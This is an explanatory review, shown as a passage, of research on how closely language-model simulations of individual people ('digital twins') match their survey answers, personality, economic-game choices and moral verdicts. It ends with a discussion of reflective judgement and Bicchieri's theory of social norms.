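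The questions within a questionnaire must also relate to one another in the same way for people and twins. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and test it in steps. Configural invariance means that the questions form the same groups in both, so that the honesty questions go together for twins as they do for people. Metric invariance means that each question is also tied to its group equally strongly in both. If "I return extra change" is central to honesty in people's answers but marginal in the twins', equal total scores can come from different mixtures of answers.

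Zhang and Ma ran these tests on four models from 2025 and 2026, using two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits. One model, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the expected five groups of questions on the first questionnaire, whatever personal information it had. No model achieved metric invariance with people on that questionnaire, and more than half of the questions were tied to their groups significantly differently than in people's answers. Results on the second questionnaire were better but partial. Zhang and Ma did not test whether equal totals mean equal levels of a trait, because twins' answers varied so much less than people's that such a test would be hard to pass. There is therefore little support for comparing a twin's average honesty with the public's.

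The twins' answers can also be more consistent than real people's. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) traces the correlations between people's answers to differences that a short profile doesn't record. A model can imitate those correlations only by inventing differences, and generative models tend to make the correlations too strong. The twins would then answer as if everyone who values honesty in business also valued it at a deathbed, a pattern Joan doesn't fit.

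Construct representation is about how answers are produced. Zhang and Ma compared the words that people and three language models associate with personality traits, stereotypes and moral foundations. The models' networks of associations formed some of the same clusters as the human networks, but fewer than half of the words appeared in both. The models were fairly small, so larger ones may match people more closely.

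A model can also infer details that the prompt doesn't give. If the prompt gives a person's age as 65, the model may answer as though she were also retired, in poor health and on a small income. The model may not separate Joan's age from her health, for example, so part of her twin's honesty score could come from what the training text associates with women in their sixties. A researcher can check for this by changing only the age in the prompt and seeing whether the score changes.

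## How closely do digital twins match real people's attitudes and choices?

Two research groups have each built digital twins of more than a thousand Americans, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about how accurate the twins are. Park and colleagues conclude that a twin is clearly more accurate when it is built from a detailed account of the person's life. Peng and colleagues call twins "funhouse mirrors" and find their answers hardly more accurate than those of a model given only the person's demographic details. Together, the results suggest that a twin's accuracy depends heavily on which questions researchers ask it.

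### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues recruited American adults in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Of the 1,458 people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, 1,052 also finished a second round with the same questions about two weeks later. The automated interviewer asked 99 scripted questions from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The script covers childhood, work, money, health, policing, race and religion, and ends with a question about what the person values most in life.

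The researchers then tested simulations of these people on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They first ran the study with GPT-4o and later repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each simulation's answer exactly matched the person's.

| Material about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
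|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3%. Simulations based on demographic details scored about one percentage point above that baseline with the newer model and below it with the older one. People's agreement with their own earlier answers on a retest was 79.5%, or 20.2 points above the baseline. The best Claude simulation scored 13.5 points above the baseline, about two thirds of that gap.

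The fine-tuned Qwen model did better still, at 75.2%. It reached only 62.2% when given the same training with demographic details alone, so examples of other people's answers helped little without more information about the person.

The 2024 version of the study became known for a higher figure, 85%. Peng and colleagues explain that this was accuracy divided by retest agreement, the measure described in the previous section, which makes results look better. The current revision reports raw accuracy. The Claude interview simulation's 69.4% excludes 27 questions because they resembled the interviewer's, many of them about facts such as education or marital status. Including them would raise its accuracy to 72.4%.

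Interviews much shorter than two hours would have given most of the benefit. Accuracy was still 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. It was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so the simulations relied mainly on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it.

The results for personality are similar. The researchers correlated each person's five trait scores with the simulated ones. The average correlation was 0.73 with demographic details and 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 when people were retested. These correlations are calculated across traits within one person, so they can be high even if the simulations barely differ from person to person. The average error is more informative. On a five-point scale, it was 0.65 with demographic details, no better than predicting the sample average for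 everyone, and 0.47 with interviews and surveys. People's own answers differed by 0.30 between the two rounds.

### A thousand simulated people as a public

A simulation can be right about most individuals and still misrepresent the public as a whole. Park and colleagues compared simulations built from demographic details with those built from interviews and surveys, measuring eight such distortions that other researchers had reported.

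| Measure | Demographic details | Interview and survey | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
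| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Index of leaning towards the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The three correlation-related measures in the middle matter most for values. Real people combine opinions from different ideologies, such as wanting lower taxes and easier divorce. When a simulation has only someone's ideology and party, nearly all its answers match that ideology. Using interviews and surveys removed more than half of this excess consistency, but the simulated public was still clearly more partisan than the real one.

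Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys closed a median of 69% of the gaps, compared with 53.5% for Claude without such training.

### Blame, harm and three other experiments

The participants and their simulations also took part in five published experiments, two of them about blame and harm. In one, people read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident. They then picked a task from a list, such as judging how much to blame and punish the employee or taking a quiz on the cost of healthcare. In the original study, people who read the deliberate version picked tasks about blame and punishment more often than those who read the accidental version.

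The other experiment tested whether people would harm a stranger for money. Some read only that the stranger was "a man", while others learned his name, age, looks and character. The original researchers found that people were more willing to harm the stranger when they knew only that he was a man. The remaining three experiments tested whether a fair procedure reduces disappointment, whether people think it is worthwhile to step into a quarrel between friends, and whether power makes people less trusting.

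Simulations built from interviews and surveys generally produced larger effects where the real effects were larger. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92, although five experiments are very few for a correlation. The simulations also overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Some of that overstatement comes from dividing by very small real effects. In the experiment on harming a stranger, the description changed participants' willingness by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

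The results of that experiment also differed by kind of simulation. Simulations built from demographic details showed a clear effect of 0.23 standard deviations, and those built from survey answers showed a clear effect of 0.16 in the opposite direction. Those with interviews showed no clear effect, and neither did the participants. The demographic simulations may have reproduced a finding from the model's training text. But an independent team replicated the original result with other participants, so the model's prediction may also have been right for people in general and wrong for these participants.

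### When generosity costs money

People can say they are generous in a survey without giving up any money, so Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games and told them that one would determine a bonus.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide $5 with another, who has no say. The trust game includes two of the five choices. The first player has $3 and chooses how much to send to the second. The researchers triple that amount, and the second player chooses how much to return. In the public goods game, four people have $4 each and can put money into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. Each player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they put in, but if all four put in everything, each ends up with $8. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player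 earns $2 and the other earns $8.

A player who cared only about money, and expected the same of everyone else, would keep everything and refuse to cooperate. Many people share and cooperate instead, and how much they do so gives evidence of their generosity and trust that an interview may not provide.

Simulations built from demographic details missed people's choices in games by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those built from interviews and surveys did no better, with an average error of 0.29, though the difference is too small to count as a real decline. Predicting the average choice in each game for everyone gives an error of 0.28. In the dictator game, the interview simulation was off by about 96 cents out of $5, and the demographic one by about 94 cents.

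Correlations across the five choices were also higher when the model was given demographic details (0.56) than when it was given interviews and surveys (0.45). Using a newer model didn't reduce the error of the interview simulations, which was 0.28 with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. As the last row of the distortion table shows, simulated players leaned more strongly than people did towards the choice that earns the most, however much information the model was given about each person.

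The fine-tuned model made nearly the same prediction for everyone and had an error of 0.24. Such a prediction can beat the mean because the median is the single prediction with the smallest average error. The fine-tuned players also erred in the other direction, contributing more than people did.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Joan, for example, could sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep the whole $5. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation made fairly selfish people more generous, but had less effect on people who were already generous. Two people might therefore give the same amount in public but very different amounts in private.

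A simpler possible explanation is that the simulations lacked relevant information, since the transcripts almost never hinted at how someone would play. The researchers propose asking people how they would divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If a few such answers were enough to predict real choices, the problem was mostly missing information; otherwise, people's stated generosity probably does differ from their actual generosity.

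The games leave less room for improvement than the survey because people's own choices were inconsistent. Their choices changed by 0.21 between the two rounds, only 0.07 less than the error from predicting the average.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested twins on previously unpublished material, along with some established experiments. Between April and June 2025, they recruited 1,784 people for 19 new studies from the Twin-2K-500 panel, whose members had already answered more than 500 questions. The researchers came from different fields and chose their own topics, including news sharing, privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Before collecting data, they registered 164 outcomes on which to compare people with their twins.

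Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's entire earlier record. As in the previous section, accuracy means how close a twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. Correlations are calculated across people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
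| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of additional answers barely changed accuracy, and the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could easily be chance. They helped somewhat in telling people apart, though a correlation of 0.20 is weak. The twins' group averages differed from people's averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate makes them only about as accurate as asking ten people.

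Correlations between digital twins and the people they simulated were higher for outcomes about conflict, helping others and personality. They were lower for politics, and lower still where one answer was obviously more respectable, because twins tended to choose it. This is a serious weakness for modeling moral character, since people often know which answer would make them look good.

Peng and colleagues then looked for systematic ways in which the twins went wrong and described five.

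- *Insufficient individuation* means that twins resemble the underlying model too closely. Their answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.175 from answers the model gave with no information about anyone, and by 0.252 from the answers of the person they were supposed to represent.
- *Stereotyping* means leaning too heavily on demographic details. Twins with the full record differed by only 0.132 from twins that had nothing but those details.
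- *Representation bias* means that twins fit some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- *Ideological bias* covers opinions that the twins held more often than their people did. Twins were readier to believe that others are fair and trustworthy and to pay taxes for better healthcare, but also more comfortable with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
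- *Hyper-rationality* means knowing and reasoning too well. Twins showed near-perfect knowledge in quizzes where people made mistakes. They also failed to show some well-known human biases, unless the test was famous. People tend to stay with whatever option they get by default, and twins did this strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly written one.

### The same distortions with richer material

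In the current revision, Park and colleagues checked their own simulations for these five distortions and found that two reversed when the simulations were built from interviews and surveys. These simulations matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic details matched the person 61% of the time and the simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. The simulations built from interviews and surveys also agreed slightly more often with the person than with the demographic stereotype, by 3.6 percentage points. Those built from the paragraph people wrote about themselves agreed more often with the stereotype, by 15.6 points.

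Differences in accuracy between groups mostly shrank. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted educational groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 to 5.2. People's own consistency varied about as much between these groups, so we shouldn't expect twins to narrow these gaps much further. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

The remaining two comparisons are weaker. Park and colleagues found almost no slant towards liberal or conservative answers, but the bias Peng and colleagues described was mainly an overly positive view of people and technology, which a test of party politics could miss. Hyper-rationality appeared in both projects, but one tested it with money games and the other mostly with knowledge and reasoning tasks.

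### Why the two projects disagree

The newer model explains little of the disagreement. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by about 4 points for every kind of simulation, while adding interviews and survey answers to demographic details raised it by about 12 points with either model. Rich material therefore already helped in 2024 with GPT-4o, which is weaker than some of the models Peng and colleagues tried without success, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

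Interviews don't seem to explain the difference between the two projects' results either. In the first project, survey answers alone did as well as interviews alone, and the twins in the second project had more survey answers to work with. Combining interviews and survey answers added about 3 points over either one alone, which is useful but far too little to account for the difference.

The two projects also used different scores, but Park and colleagues do report an average correlation for survey questions with ordered answers. It was 0.64, compared with 0.76 when participants retook the survey. This type of correlation tends to come out higher than the ordinary kind, but it is normally calculated across people, like the other project's 0.20. The gap between 0.64 and 0.20 is too wide for the choice of score to explain all of it.

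The best-supported explanation is how closely the test questions resembled the material in the prompt. For 200 of the participants in the interview study, Claude judged that the rest of a person's survey record stated or implied 55% of the General Social Survey answers to be predicted. The 19 new studies asked about subjects such as online advertising and streaming, but more than half of the record in those prompts was personality questions.

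The money games support this explanation. They used the same people, model and transcripts, but the advantage of rich material disappeared when the questions moved away from what the transcripts covered. The comparison is imperfect because the games also introduced real money. Closeness to the transcripts also can't explain the whole advantage on the survey, because interviews still gave a 5-point advantage over demographic details on questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied.

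Peng and colleagues offer evidence that the personal information given to the twins could not support much better predictions. They trained a conventional statistical model on the same information and up to 650 participants' answers to each question, but its predictions still correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did when it was trained on answers from about 180 people, which is respectable because the twins don't need any of these answers.

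Outsiders can check Peng and colleagues' work more fully than Park and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues published their data and code, and several of them had built the twins whose shortcomings they reported. Park and colleagues share their code and let academics apply for access to the survey responses, but keep the interviews private to protect participants. Three of them co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. The team states that it designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, though it made the revisions afterwards.

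### Tests in Europe

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for detailed personal information when simulating people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. The researchers built one set of simulations from seven demographic details and another from about 175 survey answers per person, then asked both sets about retirement and money. The demographic simulations gave answers too close to the average and too few wrong or "don't know" answers. Using survey answers reduced both problems but didn't remove them. The finding is not fully independent of the interview study, because two of the researchers also worked on that study and the lead researcher's employer, the insurer AXA, helped to fund it.

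A separate Canadian team, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), got a less encouraging result in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*. They used a Dutch panel that has questioned the same households for years. For each of 500 people, they gave three recent models the person's background details and a summary of their answers from before 2023, sometimes adding the earlier answers most relevant to the question. The models then predicted the person's later answers.

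In the larger of their two tests, the simulations used people's answers to one-off surveys to predict their answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, politics and religion. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 51.5% of people's answers with background details alone and at most 53.6% with the survey history. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% with no personal information, 50.7% with background details and 53.1% with the survey history. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the General Social Survey because the questions differ, but the gain from adding a person's history is much smaller than 12 points. That fits the idea that a person's history helps more when it is close to the questions being predicted, since here the two came from different surveys. The models also saw a summary and selected answers rather than the full record, and two of the three were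 small, fast versions.

The personas matched real people better as a group than individually. The distance between simulated and real distributions of answers (zero means identical) fell from 0.53 without personal information to 0.31 with GPT-5.4 and the most relevant earlier answers. The match was closest on family, politics and values, and religion. But when Jia and colleagues grouped people with similar answers into clusters and did the same with the personas, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. A simulated Dutch public can therefore have roughly the right mix of values without reproducing which people have similar values.

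Jia and colleagues also examined what made a prediction likely to be correct. How much people disagreed about a question mattered most, followed by the number of possible answers and how common the person's pattern of answers was. Gender, age and type of household made little difference. The personas were most reliable for people with common patterns of answers, on questions where most people agree. In those cases, predicting the most common answer would have worked nearly as well.

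## Can a simulation predict one person's moral judgements?

A few studies have directly tested predictions of one person's values or moral verdicts. Language models given only a description of the person have usually done poorly. Systems trained on that person's earlier verdicts, or on other people's answers to the same questions, have usually done better. How well any system could do is less clear, because people don't always give the same moral verdict when asked the same question again.

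### Survey answers about values

The largest of these studies is the World Values Survey test by Jiang and colleagues, who call their collection of answers IndieValueCatalog. As described earlier, GPT-4o scored 63.5% when given 200 of a person's statements, while choosing the most common answer scored 65.0%.

The researchers tested the models on 800 people and hid a different set of 39 questions in each of three rounds. GPT-4o scored 54.8% with no information about the person, 60.3% with only demographic statements, such as age group, and about the same, 60.6%, with 50 statements of opinion. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 64.7%, just under the score for choosing the most common answer.

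The benefit of knowing someone's opinions varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the questions | GPT-4o, no information | GPT-4o, 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
| Trust in other people | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Ethical values and norms | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% |

Ethical questions were among the easier ones to predict, but that may be partly because people agree about them. The 12-point gain is better evidence that the statements helped. But the respondents came from more than 70 countries, and a person's religious and political opinions give a fair idea of which part of the world they live in. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model recognising the moral views common in a person's country. To find out whether a model can tell a person from their neighbours, a researcher would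 have to compare people within one country.

GPT-4o did much worse when it also had to predict how strongly people held their views, for instance whether someone felt "very" or "quite" secure. It scored 35.6% with 200 statements and 40.7% with demographic statements alone, while choosing the most common answer scored 48.7%. The models in this comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

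The fine-tuned Llama model described earlier improved a little with more training data. Trained on 1,600 people's answers to each question, it scored 74.7%, slightly higher than copying the answers of similar respondents from the whole pool of about 92,000.

### Twenty choices about kidneys

The kidney study described earlier, which found that models vary much less than people do, also tested whether models could predict a person's judgements of particular cases, rather than their survey answers about values. Each of 132 people had made 40 choices between two patients. The researchers gave eight language models 20 of each person's choices and had them predict the other 20 as if they were that person. They also fitted two conventional models to the same 20 choices, separately for each person: a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network.

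| Method | Two patients to choose from | Coin flip also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language models, no examples | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| Average of eight language models, 20 examples | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 examples | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Decision tree | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Neural network | 82.4% | 76.1% |

On average, reading 20 of a person's choices barely changed the language models' accuracy. The tree and the network learned only from those same 20 choices, so the choices contained useful information that the language models did not use. In the tests of digital twins, by contrast, the conventional methods that beat language models had access to other people's answers to the same questions.

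The conventional models are far narrower. A network fitted to choices between kidney patients can't produce a verdict on a doctor who lies. The test also doesn't compare its predictions with what the average person would choose, so some of the network's 82% may come from preferences that most people share, such as favouring the young. Among the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from the examples, which gives some reason to expect better results from later models.

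### Who was at fault?

Everyday disputes are harder to reduce to a few features. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tried to predict each person's verdicts separately, using about 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people on social media posts about conflicts. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, continued this work with posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a given commenter would find a new post's author at fault, based on the post and some of the commenter's other comments from the forum.

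| Information about the commenter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All other comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |

About 70% of all verdicts on the forum are "not at fault", so always giving that verdict would be right about 70% of the time. The best classifier's accuracy was little more than a point higher. Macro F1 is more informative because it averages separate scores for the two verdicts. Always answering "not at fault" would score only about 41, below the classifier's score, so the classifier did recognise some of the cases in which a commenter blamed the author.

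Henderson and colleagues found that 20 similar comments predicted verdicts less well than five, probably because each additional comment was less relevant than the last. They had expected more comments to be better. They also sorted comments by what people revealed about themselves, such as their age, work, family or opinions. None of these categories predicted verdicts as well as the five most similar comments, about three quarters of which fell into none of the categories. What Joan wrote about another family secret would probably help more than knowing she is in her sixties to predict how she would judge a woman who hides a diagnosis from her sister. In the tests of digital twins, rich material also helped most when it was closely related to the question.

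### Thousands of labels from each person

With enough data, a model can learn a person's moral outlook in some detail. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used a dataset in which 23 trained annotators labelled the moral content of 35,108 tweets, about 5,000 each on average. They decided, for instance, whether a tweet expressed loyalty, betrayal or neither. They often disagreed, and researchers usually combine such labels into one supposedly correct answer.

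Ren and colleagues predicted each annotator's own labels instead. In the simpler of their two versions, every annotator has a fixed adjustment for each label:

score(tweet, label, person) = shared score(tweet, label) + adjustment(person, label)

This adjustment is the same for every tweet, so it can represent someone who sees betrayal everywhere but not someone who sees it only in politics. In the second version, each annotator has their own weights, which the model applies to its numerical summary of the tweet, so the adjustment can depend on the content.

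A standard classifier with no information about the annotators had an average F1 score of 62.6. The fixed adjustments raised it to 66.8 and the personal weights to 72.8. More than half of the improvement therefore came from differences that depend on the tweet, which resemble the question-specific deviations that digital twins mostly missed. However, the annotators worked in groups that labelled different tweets, so some of the differences that seem personal may be shared by a group. Recognising betrayal in a tweet is also easier than deciding whether an act was wrong, and the model can't predict the labels of a person who hasn't already labelled some tweets.

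### Putting a person's values into words

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to predict new people's ratings without losing the detail in their past ratings. One language model turns some of a person's ratings into a value profile, a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model, fine-tuned on other people's ratings, uses this profile to predict the rest of the person's ratings.

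To find out how much of the information in a person's ratings survives in the profile, the researchers measured how much the profile and the ratings each lower the surprisal of that person's answers. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the real answer. In an invented example, suppose p is 0.50 with no information about the person, 0.60 with the profile, and 0.64 with the ratings themselves. The surprisal is then 1.00, 0.74 and 0.64 bits. The profile removes 0.26 bits and the ratings remove 0.36, so the profile keeps nearly three-quarters of the usable information.

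In the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70%. They were also more informative than demographic details, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party allegiance is a strong predictor. The evidence on morality is weaker than it appears, because the "raters" in the one dataset of moral judgements seem to be values such as honesty rather than people. The results for real people come mainly from political opinions and ratings of hateful or toxic text.

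One advantage of a profile over weights or a long transcript is that the person it describes can read it. Joan might read in hers that she values honesty but puts kindness first when someone is dying, and she can correct that if it's wrong.

### Does the person have a fixed answer?

All of these tests count a person's recorded answer as correct. But in the study of repeated kidney choices described earlier, Boerstler and colleagues found that people sometimes changed their answers in controversial cases. They cite similar work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

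The larger of the two kidney experiments had 52 participants after exclusions. Each session contained 60 choices, with the same six pairs of patients appearing twice. Only five participants chose the same patient every time a pair was repeated, for all six pairs. In the controversial cases, some people always chose the same patient and others split their answers evenly.

Individuals were still much more consistent than the group. In one pair, always predicting the majority's choice, patient A, would have been right 52.9% of the time. But participants stuck to their own usual choice 86.4% of the time. A simulation that predicted each person's usual choice could therefore have been more than 30 percentage points more accurate than one that always predicted the majority's.

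The reversals don't look like carelessness. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the pair just described. The best predictor of reversals was how close the decision was. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain them well. The researchers fitted a choice model to each person and found that people were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close. In the controversial cases, the gap in scores correlated with consistency at 0.43.

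This makes individual models harder to build, because close calls are also the most informative. Someone who chooses a parent of two over a healthier patient without children shows how much dependents matter to her. But if she might choose differently tomorrow, a model based on that answer could be wrong about her.

Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to different sessions by having them choose between every possible pair of patients. Models fitted to the same person's sessions made the same choice for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models fitted to different people. On this measure, people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the comparison probably understates how distinctive they are. Fitting a model to just 60 choices introduces error, so even an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly showed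 only 88.6% agreement between sessions. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so they contained less of this error.

### Thresholds, ties and second thoughts

The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* help explain why people waver. Between January and July 2024, the researchers asked 20 Americans to choose which of two patients should get a kidney and to explain their choices. Two of the three pairs of patients were controversial ones from the study of repeated choices.

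Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that simple weights can't represent. Some ignored small differences. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. They can hardly have held that rule before the interview, since it depended on a fact they had just heard.

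People also gave different reasons for the same preference. Some counted a history of heavy drinking against a patient because they thought he might not look after the new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for their past behaviour. Both groups would pass over a man who still drinks, but they might disagree about a man who has been sober for ten years. A model given only cases of men who still drink could not predict this disagreement.

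Six of the 20 said they were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted to know more about the patients. Four changed an opinion they had already given. All of this happened within a single conversation, though 20 people are too few to estimate how common it is.

Being unsure is different from having no preference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who sees two patients as equally deserving might pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing her view at all. They cite work by McElfresh and others, who also collected the choices used in the 132-person test, on modelling this kind of indecision explicitly. A simple way to do it is to add a margin, t, to the choice model from an earlier section:

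- choose A if U_A − U_B is greater than t
- choose B if U_B − U_A is greater than t
- otherwise, leave it to chance

In the worked example from that section, patient A's score was 0.78 higher than patient B's, which gives a 69% chance of choosing A under the original formula. If the person's margin is 1, the gap is too small to matter to her, and she would rather flip a coin. Both models allow for variation in her answers, but only the one with the margin represents her view that neither patient has the better claim.

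### What should a simulation do when answers change?

Suppose Joan judges the lying doctor in ten sessions. She says he did right (R) six times and wrong (W) four times. Her answers could come in either of these orders:

- R W R R W R W R R W
- R R R R R R W W W W

The measure Boerstler and colleagues used would give both sequences a consistency of 60%. Joan seems to lean towards the doctor in the first, with some random variation in her answers, but seems to have changed her mind in the second. A third possibility is that she has no settled view and works out an answer each time, so her verdict depends on what she has just heard or thought about. A faithful simulation should treat these three cases differently.

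If the variation in a person's answers to the same moral question is noise, a simulation of her should usually give her most frequent answer and report how often she departs from it. Imitating her slips would make the simulation less accurate, because its slips would rarely occur when hers do. A researcher simulating a whole population might still include slips, because without them people would look more decided than they are.

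If Joan has really changed her mind, averaging her old and new answers gives a view she never held. Suppose she used to approve of what the doctor did and now condemns it. A model that predicts a 60% chance of approval is wrong about both her old view and her new one. Researchers should date the simulation's material and have the simulation rely on her later answers. They should also be careful when testing it against old held-out answers, because a model that has correctly picked up her new view will seem to fail.

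The third case, in which Joan forms her verdict while answering, is the hardest. She has no stored verdict for the model to retrieve, and a single confident prediction would misrepresent her. The model should instead change its answer under the conditions that would change hers. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants and half of the simulations that the doctor's patient had asked for the truth, then comparing the shifts in their answers. They would need to compare individuals' shifts as well as the average shift.

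The kidney experiments don't show how common each case is. Longer response times and close scores suggest that many reversals come from difficult decisions, and the differences between sessions suggest that some people also changed how they decided. Mood or surroundings could also have contributed, but nobody recorded them.

### The verdict she gives or the one she would stand by

Even a simulation that handled all this well would be copying the verdicts Joan gives now, some of which she might disown if she thought about them longer. A simulation could instead aim at her reflective values, the judgements she would endorse after learning the relevant facts, hearing the best objections and taking her time. Rawls proposed a similar process, in which people adjust their principles and their verdicts on cases until the two fit together.

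When the stakes are high, there is a good case for predicting the judgements a person would reach on reflection rather than the ones they make now. Boerstler and colleagues argue that nobody should be denied a kidney because of someone's passing mood. The interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, similarly argues that models should capture the rules people have thought through and leave out slips in applying them. Reflection can also correct faults more serious than slips. If Joan judges a homeless man more harshly than her neighbour for the same act, she may be ashamed when someone points it out. A simulation that copied her present verdicts would preserve the double standard.

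But we can check Joan's present verdict by asking her, which often isn't possible with her reflective one. It is also unclear how much reflection is enough, or whose objections she ought to hear. She might reach one conclusion after a week of talking to nurses and another after a week of talking to her brother, who never forgave the doctor. Whoever builds the simulation has to choose the conditions for her reflection, and may end up attributing their own morality to Joan.

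Language models bring a particular risk here, because the simulated people in earlier sections were already too consistent. Joan gave up a job over false delivery notes, so a model given her transcript might conclude that on reflection she would condemn the doctor too. But Joan may have thought about it for years and decided that mercy matters more than honesty at a deathbed, though honesty still matters at work. The model would then have removed a distinction she cares about, and it would be hard to tell this error from real insight into her values.

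Researchers could test part of the reflective target by recording Joan's first verdict, giving her relevant facts and objections, and asking her again a week later. The model would have to predict the second verdict from material collected before the first. It should also do better than simply predicting that she won't change her mind. That prediction will often be right, because people repeated their usual choice about 99% of the time in the uncontroversial kidney cases. Most of the evidence would therefore come from the people who did revise their verdicts.

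Asking Joan to correct a written profile of her values would be an easier check, though she might approve a flattering description that doesn't fit her verdicts. She should correct the profile before she sees any argument from the simulation. People often rate a model's moral justifications above those written by humans, so she might accept a conclusion because it was well argued.

Which judgements a simulation should predict depends on its use. A pollster needs the judgements people hold now, including hasty and prejudiced ones, because those are what the public would say if asked. A committee writing rules for kidney transplants has more reason to want considered judgements, but it can get those from its own members by giving them the facts and time to argue.

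## Can simulated people apply social norms and understand others?

Joan's verdict on the lying doctor is her own, but her habit of not asking bereaved families how someone died depends on what she believes about her neighbours. A model that reproduced this habit without those beliefs couldn't predict when she would ask.

### Norms and expectations

In Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think one ought to (a normative expectation). Her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006) adds that a norm exists in a group as long as enough members know the rule and have this conditional preference. Whether they follow the rule depends on whether they think the conditions hold, so a norm can exist even while nobody follows it.

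A simplified version of Joan's preference is a rule with two thresholds:

keep quiet if e ≥ a and n ≥ b

Here e is the share of her neighbours Joan believes keep quiet, and n is the share she believes think people ought to. Suppose the thresholds a and b are both 0.6, and she puts e at 0.95 and n at 0.9. Both shares are above their thresholds, so she keeps quiet. Then a friend convinces her that most of the street would welcome the question, and n falls to 0.3. At the next funeral she asks, even though she has never seen anyone do so. A model that had learned only that Joan doesn't ask would predict her behaviour correctly at the first funeral but not at the second.

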